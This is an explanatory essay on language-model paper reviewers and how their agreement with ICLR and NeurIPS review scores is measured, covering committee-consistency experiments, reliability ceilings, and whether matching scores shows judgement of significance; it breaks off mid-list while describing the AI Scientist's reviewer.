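# Language-model paper reviewers measured against conference review scores

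## Conference review scores and how far human panels agree

An automated reviewer is a language model, with its prompts and post-processing, that reads a research paper and returns a written review, scores and often an accept-or-reject decision. Researchers have been building them since 2023, mostly for machine learning, which publishes much of its work at conferences. The largest of these conferences now receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. Some organisers already use automated reviewers at scale. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the AAAI conference used one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

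Researchers usually test an automated reviewer by giving it papers that people have already reviewed and measuring how well it reproduces the human scores and decisions. A reviewer that does well may be judging the significance of the research to its field, or it may have picked up reviewing conventions, such as expecting long lists of baselines whether or not the result matters. How much we can learn from a close match depends first on what the human reviewers mean by their scores and whether a second group of reviewers would have given the same ones.

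### From submission to decision

Most of the evidence comes from two conferences with similar procedures, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The fullest account is *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by the four program chairs of NeurIPS 2021.

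That year authors submitted 9,122 papers by the end of May, with their names removed. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them. When authors first saw their reviews, on 3 August, 99.7% of the papers still under consideration had at least three. Authors had a week to respond in writing. The reviewers of each paper then discussed it, consulting the authors again where needed, and could revise their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, led the discussion, judged the quality of the reviews and summarized them. The area chair then recommended rejecting the paper or accepting it as a poster, a spotlight or an oral presentation, in rising order of prominence. Ninety-five senior area chairs evened out standards among the 708 area chairs, and the program chairs made the final decisions. They accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%.

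*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counts 19,814 submissions to ICLR 2026. The organisers rejected 908 without review, authors withdrew another 5,063 before a decision, and 13,726 received a decision. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) retrieved nearly all of the decided papers and found 224 orals, 5,128 posters and 8,366 rejections. The acceptance rate was therefore 39% among decided papers, but only 28 to 29% among all papers that reviewers rated. Studies of automated reviewers use both denominators, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

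An ICLR review has a written part (summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions to the authors) and five scores. Three of the scores rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez define soundness as whether the evidence supports the claims and the results are technically correct, presentation as how clearly the paper communicates, and contribution as whether the paper offers the ICLR community new, relevant and sufficiently valuable knowledge. A paper need not beat the best existing method to earn a high contribution score. Of the five scores, contribution is the closest to a measure of significance. The fourth score is the overall score, which ICLR calls the rating. It is a single recommendation for or against acceptance that reflects the paper's value to the community as a whole. The fifth, confidence, records how sure the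 reviewer is and how well the reviewer knows the topic.

NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 did not score significance separately. They discussed it in the text, alongside originality, quality and clarity, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Each score had a description. A 6 meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold", and a 10 meant a seminal paper in the top 5% of those accepted. An overall score is therefore a judgment about a particular venue's threshold, not a measurement of merit. The scale can also change from year to year. In the preprint *The Review Lottery*, independent researcher Huang (2026) recovered ICLR's scales from the scores on record. Reviewers chose from ten values in 2017–2019 and 2021, from four (1, 3, 6 and 8) in 2020, and from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2022–2025. In 2026 the values became 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A 6 was therefore the second-highest score available in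 2020 but the third-highest in 2026.

Area chairs can overrule the scores, but their decisions usually follow them closely. Huang fitted a simple model that predicts the ICLR decision from the mean score, the spread of the scores and the year. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the model assigned the accepted paper the higher chance of acceptance about 93% of the time. Still, most papers score close to the threshold, so small changes in score can change decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analyzes 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 and treats acceptance as a cut-off on the mean score. Under that rule, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step on the scale.

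### Why OpenReview became the standard test

ICLR and many other conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview and publish the results there afterwards, but how much they publish varies. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR releases everything, NeurIPS releases reviews for accepted papers, and ICML releases neither reviews nor decisions. NeurIPS releases reviews for rejected papers only if their authors opt in. ICLR dominates the literature on automated reviewers mainly because a test of accept-or-reject decisions needs rejected papers.

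The record is also large and free to use. Earlier work on predicting review scores relied on PeerRead, a collection with fewer than 1,000 submissions. Hoepner and colleagues gathered 34,646 submissions and 128,602 reviews from OpenReview, and Huang used 36,113 papers from ICLR alone. Judging reviews directly takes much more work. Kim and colleagues needed 45 scientists and 469 hours to rate the individual criticisms in the reviews of 82 papers. Each year also adds papers that cannot have been in existing models' training data. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose their three models because the training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period.

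OpenReview overwrites a reviewer's first score when the reviewer changes it, so the public scores are usually the final ones, given after the authors' reply and the discussion. A model that reads only the paper is therefore compared with people who have also read that reply and one another's opinions. The discussion also brings scores closer together. Huang cites a measurement of ICLR ratings in which disagreement between reviewers shrank by roughly 9 to 10% after the authors' reply.

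### Rank correlation, with five papers

Studies usually summarise the match between a model and a human panel with a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that says how similarly two sets of scores order the same papers. The common version is Spearman's rho. Take five invented papers:

| Paper | Panel's mean score | Panel's rank | Model's score | Model's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
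| A | 8.0 | 1 | 7.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 2 | 8.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5.5 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 6.0 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3.0 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 1 |

With n papers and no ties, rho is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the last column. Here that is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, a high correlation. Yet with an acceptance line at 6, the panel accepts A and B while the model accepts all five. The model orders the papers well, but its placement (where its scores fall on the scale) is poor, and rho measures only the ordering.

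Rho also weighs a mistake by how many places a paper moves, regardless of which paper it is. If the model had ranked the papers B, C, D, A, E, dropping the panel's favourite to fourth, rho would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 for the order A, E, B, C, D, which raises the panel's least favourite to second. The first error matters far more to anyone looking for significant research. Several figures below are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and measure how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. A constant shift up or down the scale doesn't change them either.

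### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how often a second committee would reach the same decision. In 2014 the program chairs drew 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the field. Authors knew their paper was in the experiment and wrote two separate replies. The process was completed for 166 papers. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, revisited the data seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

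The 2021 chairs ran a larger version. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions in OpenReview, assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between the two copies. The committees did not know a second copy existed. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out. In both years the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, although in 2021 a paper could still be rejected for a fatal flaw.

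| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Acceptances by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers that both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

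In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Huang warns against confusing the two years' 50.6% figures, because the 2014 figure is the share of acceptances that the other committee also accepted (44 of 87), while the 2021 figure is the share it rejected. The two results are nearly the same only because both shares happen to be close to half.

The chance row assumes two committees that each accept 22.7% of papers by lottery. They would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Disagreement between the real committees was about a third lower. They agreed more on rejections than on acceptances. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. Later studies use the 2021 result as the human baseline for automated reviewers.

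Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the acceptance threshold. Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could reasonably move one step up or down, and counting differences within that margin as agreement lowers the 2021 inconsistency rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked how they viewed the disagreement. In 48% of the answers, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. But the chairs' comments also described real disputes about the value of a contribution, and cases in which one committee had caught an incorrect proof or close prior work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

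The committees agreed least on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, where significance should count most. Across all pairs, one committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with three in common. That is only 8% better than a lottery at the same rate. Chairs choose these papers partly for their broad interest, not just their review scores, so the result is little evidence about the scores themselves. It does suggest that experienced researchers with the reviews in front of them do not agree on which accepted papers stand out.

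In the 2021 experiment, some authors put most of their effort into defending the copy that was doing better, and in 50 pairs they left comments only on that copy, which could have added disagreement. Duplicated papers were indeed accepted less often than the rest, at 22.7% compared with 25.8%. The 118 papers whose authors withdrew them lower the measured disagreement, because they count as agreement. Excluding them raises the rate of different decisions to 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

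ICLR has no experiment on record in which two committees reviewed the same papers, as NeurIPS does. Huang estimated how often two such committees would disagree by fitting a statistical model to nine years of ICLR scores and simulating pairs of committees. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25% of decided papers. These estimates are probably low, because the model gives 21.9% disagreement when fitted to ICLR 2021 scores with four reviewers per committee and the NeurIPS experiment's acceptance rate, while that experiment found 26.6%. Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement over the years, although submissions grew roughly 24-fold. Committee size has a larger effect, as going from two simulated reviewers to four lowers disagreement by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points.

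### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: what all reviewers of the paper share, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of this particular paper. They fitted this model to around 6,000 scores from 2014 and estimated variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. After removing leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers of the same paper do not share, which is why averaging over a larger panel helps.

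The reliability of one reviewer is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from the shared part. It is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers picked at random for the same paper. The reliability of a panel's mean is the same share for the average of k reviewers, and it is the correlation to expect between that average and the average of a fresh panel of equal size. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the private part by k. If one reviewer has reliability r, the panel's mean therefore has reliability

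k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, computed these quantities for ICLR 2025, using the 8,655 papers that authors had not withdrawn. (Fan Huang, of this pair, is not the author of *The Review Lottery*.) One reviewer has a reliability of 0.327. A paper received 4.05 reviews on average, so the mean has

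4.05 × 0.327 / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 1.324 / 1.997 = 0.663.

The reliability of the mean score limits how closely any automated reviewer can match the published means. Even a predictor that returned the shared part of each score exactly would not correlate with them at 1, because averaging does not fully remove the private opinions of the four people who happened to review each paper. The highest expected correlation for any predictor, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of that reliability, √0.663 ≈ 0.81. If a predictor tracks the shared part imperfectly, its expected correlation with the published means is its correlation with the shared part times 0.81.

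A single human reviewer falls far short of this, because that reviewer has private opinions too. The expected correlation between two noisy measures of the same thing is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For one ICLR 2025 reviewer against the mean of the roughly three others, the formulas give about 0.44. Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. Hoepner and colleagues' data give 0.504 across all ICLR papers and 0.412 in a small sample from 2024. A model could therefore predict the scores much better than one person does. That would not show better judgement, because the model might only have learned the reviewers' average taste and have few opinions of its own.

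The ceiling of 0.81 is probably too high. It comes from agreement among reviewers on the same panel, who talk to one another before their scores become final. Comparing two independent committees is a cleaner test. In 2014, the committees' scores correlated at 0.55, which, with panels of three, implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence called this correlation consistent with their share of one half, but that share is the reliability of a single reviewer, and the averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Working backwards in the same way from the 2021 committee correlation of 0.586, Huang gets 0.26 for committees of four and 0.32 for committees of three. Huang argues that discussion makes a panel look more consistent than independent reviewers would be, but allows that a different spread of papers could explain part of the gap. If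 the 2021 correlation stands for the reliability of a panel's mean, the ceiling is √0.586, or about 0.77.

Reliability also depends on which papers are compared. In the formula, the private part of the scores stays fixed, while the shared part grows as the papers differ more. Suppose the panel means have a noise variance of 1 and the papers' shared scores have a variance of 2. Reliability is then 2/3 and the ceiling is 0.82. If the papers are instead chosen to span the whole scale, and the variance of the shared scores rises to 9, reliability increases to 9/10 and the ceiling to 0.95, even though the reviewers are as noisy as before.

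For most of their tests, Huang and Zhou used 232 ICLR 2025 papers spread across the score scale: thirty from each score band between 2 and 8, plus every paper they could find in the sparse bands at 1, 9 and 10. They put the ceiling for that sample at 0.951. This is a little too high, because a paper with a mean of 9 is more likely than most to have had reviewers who all erred upwards, and selecting papers by their published means collects such cases. Studies can also change the spread of scores without planning to when they keep or drop withdrawn papers, which tend to have low scores. Huang estimates that, for ICLR 2025, the share of score variance that comes from the paper falls from 0.427 to 0.371 when withdrawn papers are excluded. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be a fair result in an ordinary pool of submissions and a weaker one in a sample spread across the scale, so two studies'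 correlations are comparable only if their samples have a similar spread.

Reviewers who know the topic agree more. In ICLR 2023, *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) finds that the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rises from 0.24 at a stated confidence of 2 to 0.49 at the maximum of 5, which only 10% of reviewers claimed. So part of what the formulas count as noise is ignorance that a better-matched reviewer would not have had. Another part is disagreement between competent people, who can differ over whether a result matters. The 2021 chairs found that even co-authors disagreed on the relative merit of their joint papers about a third of the time.

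Reliability measures only agreement. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on how many references they contain, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. They add that where errors are unavoidable, some variation may even help, because it keeps a whole class of papers from losing out every time.

### What moves the overall score

If the shared part of the score mostly reflected clear writing, a model could match it without assessing what matters in a field. Reviewers' ratings on individual criteria offer some evidence on this. Hoepner and colleagues mapped the review fields of many venues onto one scheme, in which "impact" covers contribution, significance, importance and relevance. Every criterion correlates positively with the overall score, impact and clarity most strongly, but confidence does not correlate with it.

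ICLR's own reviews give a slightly different order. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), the overall score correlates most with contribution, then with soundness. *FARS* (2026), a paper about a fully automated research system, reports the same order in 282 human reviews of 140 machine-written papers, with correlations of 0.743 for contribution, 0.652 for soundness and 0.451 for presentation. These papers were weak, and no reviewer gave any of them the top mark for contribution, so the correlations may not hold for ordinary submissions. The sources may disagree about second place because Hoepner and colleagues combined reviews from different venues. Of the 128,602 reviews they collected, only 14,773 have a score for clarity and 15,172 one for impact, and these do not all come from the same conferences. Contribution, under one name or another, ranks at or near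 the top in all three sources.

The high correlation between contribution and overall scores is some evidence that matching overall scores reflects a sense of significance, but it is weaker than it seems. The same reviewer enters all the scores on one form, and a reviewer who has decided to recommend rejection has reason to lower the contribution score to fit. The definitions also overlap, since contribution is about knowledge valuable to the ICLR community and the overall score is about the paper's value to that same community. This wording nearly guarantees a high correlation, which doesn't show what in the paper led the reviewer to either score.

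## What a model that matches the scores may have learned

Three reviewers can give a paper the same high score for different reasons. One admires the careful experiments, another thinks the result will change how people in the field work, and the third sees everything ICLR papers usually have. A language model that reproduces their scores may have learned any of these reasons, and matching scores alone are not enough to tell which.

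### Execution, significance and convention

Quality of execution is how well the authors did the work and reported it: whether the proofs are correct, the experiments support the claims, and a reader can follow the text. Significance is how much the research matters to its field. A reviewing convention is a feature of a paper that reviewers at a venue expect whether or not the result matters. Examples in machine learning are a long list of baselines (existing methods to compare the new one with), a standard order of sections, and ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes).

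Many conventions are also good practice, so they are easy to confuse with execution. An ablation is good execution when it is unclear which part of a method produces the result, but it is only a convention if reviewers mark down papers for lacking one even when the method has a single part.

Execution and significance are easier to separate, and some journals do so. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) points to PLOS ONE and PeerJ, which ask reviewers to judge technical soundness and leave significance aside. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, a study of theoretical papers in SciPost Physics, treats the three criteria as separate dimensions of quality and calls rigour arguably the least subjective. If reviewers do agree more readily on rigour, it will make up more of what their scores share, which is the only part a model can predict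 from the paper.

The overall score combines the criteria, and the effect of each criterion depends on the others. *Learning What Evaluators Value* fitted a function that predicts ICLR 2026 ratings from the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, assuming only that a higher criterion score never lowers the rating. Contribution supplied the largest share of the predictive power, 47%. But an extra point on one criterion raises the rating by about 0.4 when the other two are at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they are at 3 or 4. Reviewers therefore give a large contribution much less credit in a poorly executed paper. That may be sensible for deciding what to publish, but if a model copies this pattern, using its overall score to measure significance will underrate important work with weak execution.

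Reviewers also weigh the criteria differently. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe a familiar case in which a few reviewers reject a highly novel paper because they care far more about extensive experiments, although the wider community would have welcomed it. The AAAI 2013 chairs, who preferred "exciting but imperfect papers" to "safe but solid" ones, tried to prevent this. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and did not score 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored the rule, which would also have admitted a paper that was very clear but below average on everything else.

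Lee uses the term "commensuration" for converting several criteria into one score, and "commensuration bias" now covers two different faults. *Learning What Evaluators Value* measures the gap between each rating and the rating that the fitted community function gives for the same criteria scores. The median gap is about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale. If a simple cut-off on the mean rating determined acceptance, removing the gaps would change 16% of decisions, though some reviewers may have had good reasons that the three criteria don't capture.

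Lee is mainly concerned with a weighting that works against the aims of science, even if everyone shares it. One of her examples is the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research and lists creative discoveries among its goals. Across 32,546 grant applications from 2010, a one-point change in the score for approach (the methods) was associated with a change of 6.7 in the overall score, compared with 1.4 for innovation. If every reviewer weighted the criteria this way, none would differ from the community function, but the bias that worries Lee would remain. A model fitted to average scores would likewise smooth out individual quirks and keep the shared bias.

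### Two accounts of significance

On one account, a reviewer who calls a paper significant is predicting that later researchers will use it, either by building on its method or by giving up a line of work because of it. Later research shows whether the reviewer was right. On the other account, the reviewer is judging, as a competent peer, whether the results are worth having. Lee describes journal reviewing in this second way: novelty brings new truths, soundness concerns whether they are likely to be true, and significance identifies the most interesting or important of them. Low use in later years does not by itself show that such a judgement was wrong.

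The accounts often agree, but not always. Thousands of people may use a dataset because it is convenient, without thinking much of it as research. A proof that closes an old question may be admired but rarely used, because nobody needs to work on the question any more.

Peers can also be wrong about value. In a survey Lee cites, 72% of social-science editors considered new effects more important to advancing their field than successful replications. Lee argues that replications and null results should count as significant, because the published record becomes misleading without them. This criticism is based on the field's goals, and counting later citations could not show whether it is right.

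How to test a model depends on which account one chooses. One can test its forecasts by comparing its scores with what researchers later used. To test its judgements of value, one would ask experienced researchers how much a result matters, give them time to think, and ask this separately from whether a conference should accept the paper. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

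### The argument from matching to judgement

Getting from a close match with conference scores to a judge of significance takes four premises:

1. Conference scores measure significance.
2. The model matches the scores more closely than weak cues would allow.
3. The model's scores depend on the properties that make research significant, not on properties that merely accompany them.
4. That dependence holds for papers unlike those on which researchers tested the model.

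Therefore the model can judge significance.

A weak cue is an easily read property that tends to accompany high scores without being a good reason for them, such as the number of baselines or a fashionable topic. Weak cues can carry a model surprisingly far. Suppose that a panel's score is the sum of significance and conformity with conventions, that each has a variance of 1, and that they correlate at 0.5 because strong research groups tend to manage both. A model that reads only the conventions then correlates with the panel's score at

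(1 + 0.5) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 / √3 ≈ 0.87.

With a noise ceiling of 0.8, the correlation becomes about 0.69. The invented model would beat a single ICLR 2025 reviewer (about 0.44), even though it uses no information about significance and its scores correlate with significance at only 0.5. It would give the same score to all papers that follow the conventions equally well.

High scores would support premise 1, that the scores measure significance, if they went to papers that the field later used or that experienced researchers separately called important. They would count against it if they went to well-executed papers regardless of importance. The contribution scores and the NeurIPS committees' choices of orals and spotlights are only weak evidence either way.

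A correlation with human scores can establish premise 2 only if the model clearly outperforms a baseline that uses weak cues alone to predict scores for the same papers. The margin may shrink as researchers add more cues to the baseline. If the baseline came close to the noise ceiling, any model could beat it only slightly, even if it had learned more.

Testing premise 3, on what the scores depend on, requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Rewriting a paper without changing the research should not change its contribution score. Removing the central result, or replacing an important question with a trivial one, should lower the score even if the prose stays just as polished. Sensible written reasons are weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the score. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the same question about mental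 tests, which is whether a test measures the intended trait or something that goes with it.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, asks developers to spell out this link by naming the hidden property they want to learn about, the signal their tool detects, the decision it will inform and the assumption that connects the signal to the property. Hullman considers "scientific quality" too broad a target because it combines correctness, strength of evidence and other properties, and one signal may be much better evidence of some than of others.

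To support premise 4, a model would have to stay accurate in later years, in other fields and on papers whose authors know what it rewards. A sharp drop in accuracy in any of these settings would count against the premise. New kinds of work are the hardest test, because past scores offer the least guidance there. Hullman gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate. A reviewer who scored it on accuracy would have been right about its accuracy but missed why it was important.

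### Cases that separate them

A paper can be flawlessly executed and still unimportant. It might make a small change to a method nobody uses, compare the result with twelve baselines, include every ablation a reviewer could want and follow all the conventions. A good judge would give it a low contribution score. At ICLR, when the other criteria are high, each step down in contribution lowers the rating by about 1.2 points, so a drop from the top contribution score to the bottom lowers it by roughly 3.6. A model that still scores the paper highly is responding to execution or convention. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may only have detected that the improvement is small. Pairing the paper with one of identical form that answers an important question would help to tell whether the model is judging importance.

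Reviewers can also dislike a paper that contains an important idea. The usual example is word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two model designs behind it. According to CSPaper's forum post *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, ICLR 2013 rejected the paper with "strong reject" ratings, and it later won the NeurIPS 2023 Test of Time Award.

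Mikolov and colleagues' paper did get a place at ICLR 2013, as a workshop poster rather than in the main conference, according to the bibliography dblp. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* counts 67 submissions, of which 23 entered the main conference, 32 went to the workshop track and only 12 were rejected. The award went to a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, which NeurIPS accepted in 2013. In the public reviews of that paper, one reviewer thought the notation in an equation was wrong and wanted a fuller introduction to one of the main techniques.

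The ICLR reviewers placed an influential paper below 23 others, and a model that matched them perfectly would have done the same. This counts against premise 1 on the forecast account, but one famous case can't show how often reviewers underrate influential papers. People remember this one because the method became famous, and nobody keeps track of the workshop papers that reviewers placed correctly. The paper is also a poor test for a present-day model, which has probably been trained on text about the paper's later success. The current text may also differ from the version the reviewers scored, since its last revision was in September 2013.

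A test can compare the scores for two versions of a paper, one worded hesitantly and the other confidently, with the same claims and results. The wording is a surface feature, a property of the text that can change while the research stays the same. The presentation score may reasonably move, and the overall score may move a little with it, but the contribution score should not. However, if the first version is so obscure that a reader cannot tell what the paper found, a clearer version may reveal the significance of the work. The test is therefore fair only when a competent reader would take the same findings from both versions.

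Finally, two fields may use the same review form but value different things. Theorists may want a complete proof and see little point in experiments, while applied researchers want results on many datasets. Lee cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's observation that no single objective formula determines how to weigh scientific values, so disciplines may weigh them differently. A model fitted to the pooled scores of both fields will mostly reflect the larger field's values, and may mark down a theory paper for lacking experiments. If theory papers make up a twentieth of the test set, the model can misjudge them all with little effect on the overall correlation. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning a separate weighting for each sub-community, but consider doing so efficiently an open problem.

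### Objections and replies

On the value account, the considered opinion of a field is the right standard for significance, so a model that matched that opinion would have a strong claim to judge significance. Conference scores are a small and hurried sample of that opinion, taken from three reviewers in one month rather than from the field over ten years. So even if significance is whatever peers credit, a model that predicts these scores may not have learned it, and premise 1 is not true by definition.

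A paper by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston shows how much can change in that time. They presented a neural-network approach to language processing at ICML in 2008, and the conference gave it the Test of Time Award in 2018. Facebook (2018), which employed both of them by then, wrote that the ideas took several years to become mainstream because they differed so much from other work of the time. Some peers saw merit in the paper in 2008, since ICML accepted it, but the wider credit came later, so no model could have learned it from the reviews.

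Reviewers also weigh the criteria differently, and it is unclear whose weighting should count. Noothigattu and colleagues treat this as a voting problem. They use a function f to predict a reviewer's overall recommendation y from the criteria scores x that the same reviewer gives the paper. They require that f never falls when a criterion score rises, and choose the f that minimises the sum of |y − f(x)| over all reviews. Within the family of error measures they consider, only this one agrees with a unanimous panel, never ranks a paper below another whose recommendations are no better, and gives reviewers no incentive to misstate their views.

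When reviewers agree on the criteria scores and differ only in how they weigh them, this method returns the median recommendation. Suppose three reviewers agree that a paper is highly novel but has thin experiments, and they recommend 8, 8 and 2. The median is 8, a clear acceptance, while the mean is 6, which is borderline on many scales, so the same reviews could lead to different decisions. When the method was applied to 9,197 reviews from the IJCAI 2017 conference, its selection overlapped with the accepted papers by 79.2%. About a fifth of the programme would therefore have been different, although some of that difference may come from chairs departing from the scores.

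Other rules have drawbacks too. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) studies a trade-off between some of these conditions and capturing what most reviewers agree on. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) argues that commensuration bias is often impossible to avoid when reviewing grant proposals. Anyone who fits a model to mean scores has chosen one way of combining peers' opinions, and the fit cannot justify that choice.

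Even if peer credit did constitute significance, premises 3 and 4 would still need support. Someone who predicts court verdicts from the defence lawyer's fame may often be right without knowing any law. Similarly, a model could predict credit from the number of baselines as long as the two are correlated.

A different objection is that conventions are good evidence of quality, and often they are. Authors who run ablations are more likely to know why their method works, so a reviewer with little time does well to look for them. But how much an ablation shows depends on why the authors ran it. It is informative when it could have shown that the authors' favourite component does nothing. Once reviewers reward the presence of an ablation table, authors can fill it with comparisons they expect to win. Hullman explains the general problem in economic terms, as people shifting effort towards a visible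 signal of a hidden quality when the signal is rewarded, and away from valuable work that nobody measures. Baselines have a similar weakness, since a method can consistently beat a long list of them because the authors tuned them badly.

Hullman accepts automated checks for basic integrity, such as whether the references exist and the code reproduces the reported numbers. These checks catch real defects, but a paper that passes them may still be worthless. Hullman objects to ranking papers by signals of deeper value without stating the assumptions behind them, and doubts that any reviewer relying on such signals can be immune to gaming. A convention may therefore be good evidence in the papers used to test a model but poor evidence once authors start writing for that model.

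Human reviewers learn conventions too, so a fair comparison would give them and the model the same tests, including the same paper in two wordings. But the more the human scores reflect convention, the weaker premise 1 of the argument from matching becomes, and the less a close match shows about significance.

Human reviewers also differ in how they apply the same criteria, and Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that some of this disagreement may be reasonable. If a conference used one model with one prompt for every submission, the same blind spot could count against an unusual paper in every review.

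## How a language model is built and calibrated as a reviewer

### Predicting decisions before and after GPT-4

Computer programs could predict some conference decisions well before language models could write plausible reviews. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) released 14,784 papers in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, although only 586 had reviews and came from a venue that also disclosed its rejected papers. For each of the 427 submissions to ICLR 2017, they computed 22 simple properties, such as title length, the number of theorems and whether the paper had an appendix, and added statistics on the words in the abstract. The best of several standard classifiers predicted 65.3% of decisions correctly on held-out papers, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper.

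Kang and colleagues then removed one property at a time. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points without the appendix, by 3.8 without either the theorem count or the equation count, and by 3.5 without a check for the phrase "state of the art" in the abstract. They pointed out that such a model cannot assess the quality of the work, so these properties may accompany strong papers or bias the reviewers. The result is an early but rough measure of how well weak cues predict acceptance, because only about a twentieth of the papers are set aside for testing and the gain over rejecting everything amounts to only a few papers.

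Human reviewers in the same collection sometimes gave higher scores to papers that reported more work. In the 275 reviews from ACL 2017, a conference on language processing, the overall recommendation had a correlation of 0.59 with substance, which the reviewer instructions define mainly as the amount of work. Its correlation was only 0.16 with impact and 0.01 with soundness. At ICLR, by contrast, the strongest correlation was with contribution. The ACL sample is small and covers only volunteers, but a model fitted to those scores would have learned to favour papers that reported more work.

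Later predictors replaced the hand-picked properties with neural networks. *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including one from 2022 with an accuracy of 65.33%. This is almost the same as the PeerRead figure, but the two are comparable only if the papers and acceptance rates are similar. Some predictors also take the human reviews as input, which makes the task easier, and a labelling error in PeerRead made it easier still. According to *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021), the ICLR 2017 files label the committee's final decision as an ordinary review, so a classifier given the reviews may also receive the decision.

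GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could comment on a paper without special training on reviews. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, found that it did better when asked a specific question, such as whether the paper contained errors, than when simply asked for a review. They wrote 13 short computer-science papers with a deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. It also answered 86.6% of 119 checklist questions correctly. In another test, they asked it to choose between paired abstracts, one of which they had made clearly superior. They concluded that language models could help with specific reviewing tasks but not yet with complete evaluations.

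Around the same time, Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviews on a large scale and found a partial overlap, according to Huang and Zhou's summary. A model that raises some of the same points as a human reviewer may still be unable to weigh them against one another, which an overall score requires.

### The AI Scientist's two reviewers

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers needed a way to grade the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, built a reviewer from OpenAI's GPT-4o that works in seven steps:

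1. A program extracts the text from the PDF. The figures are lost.
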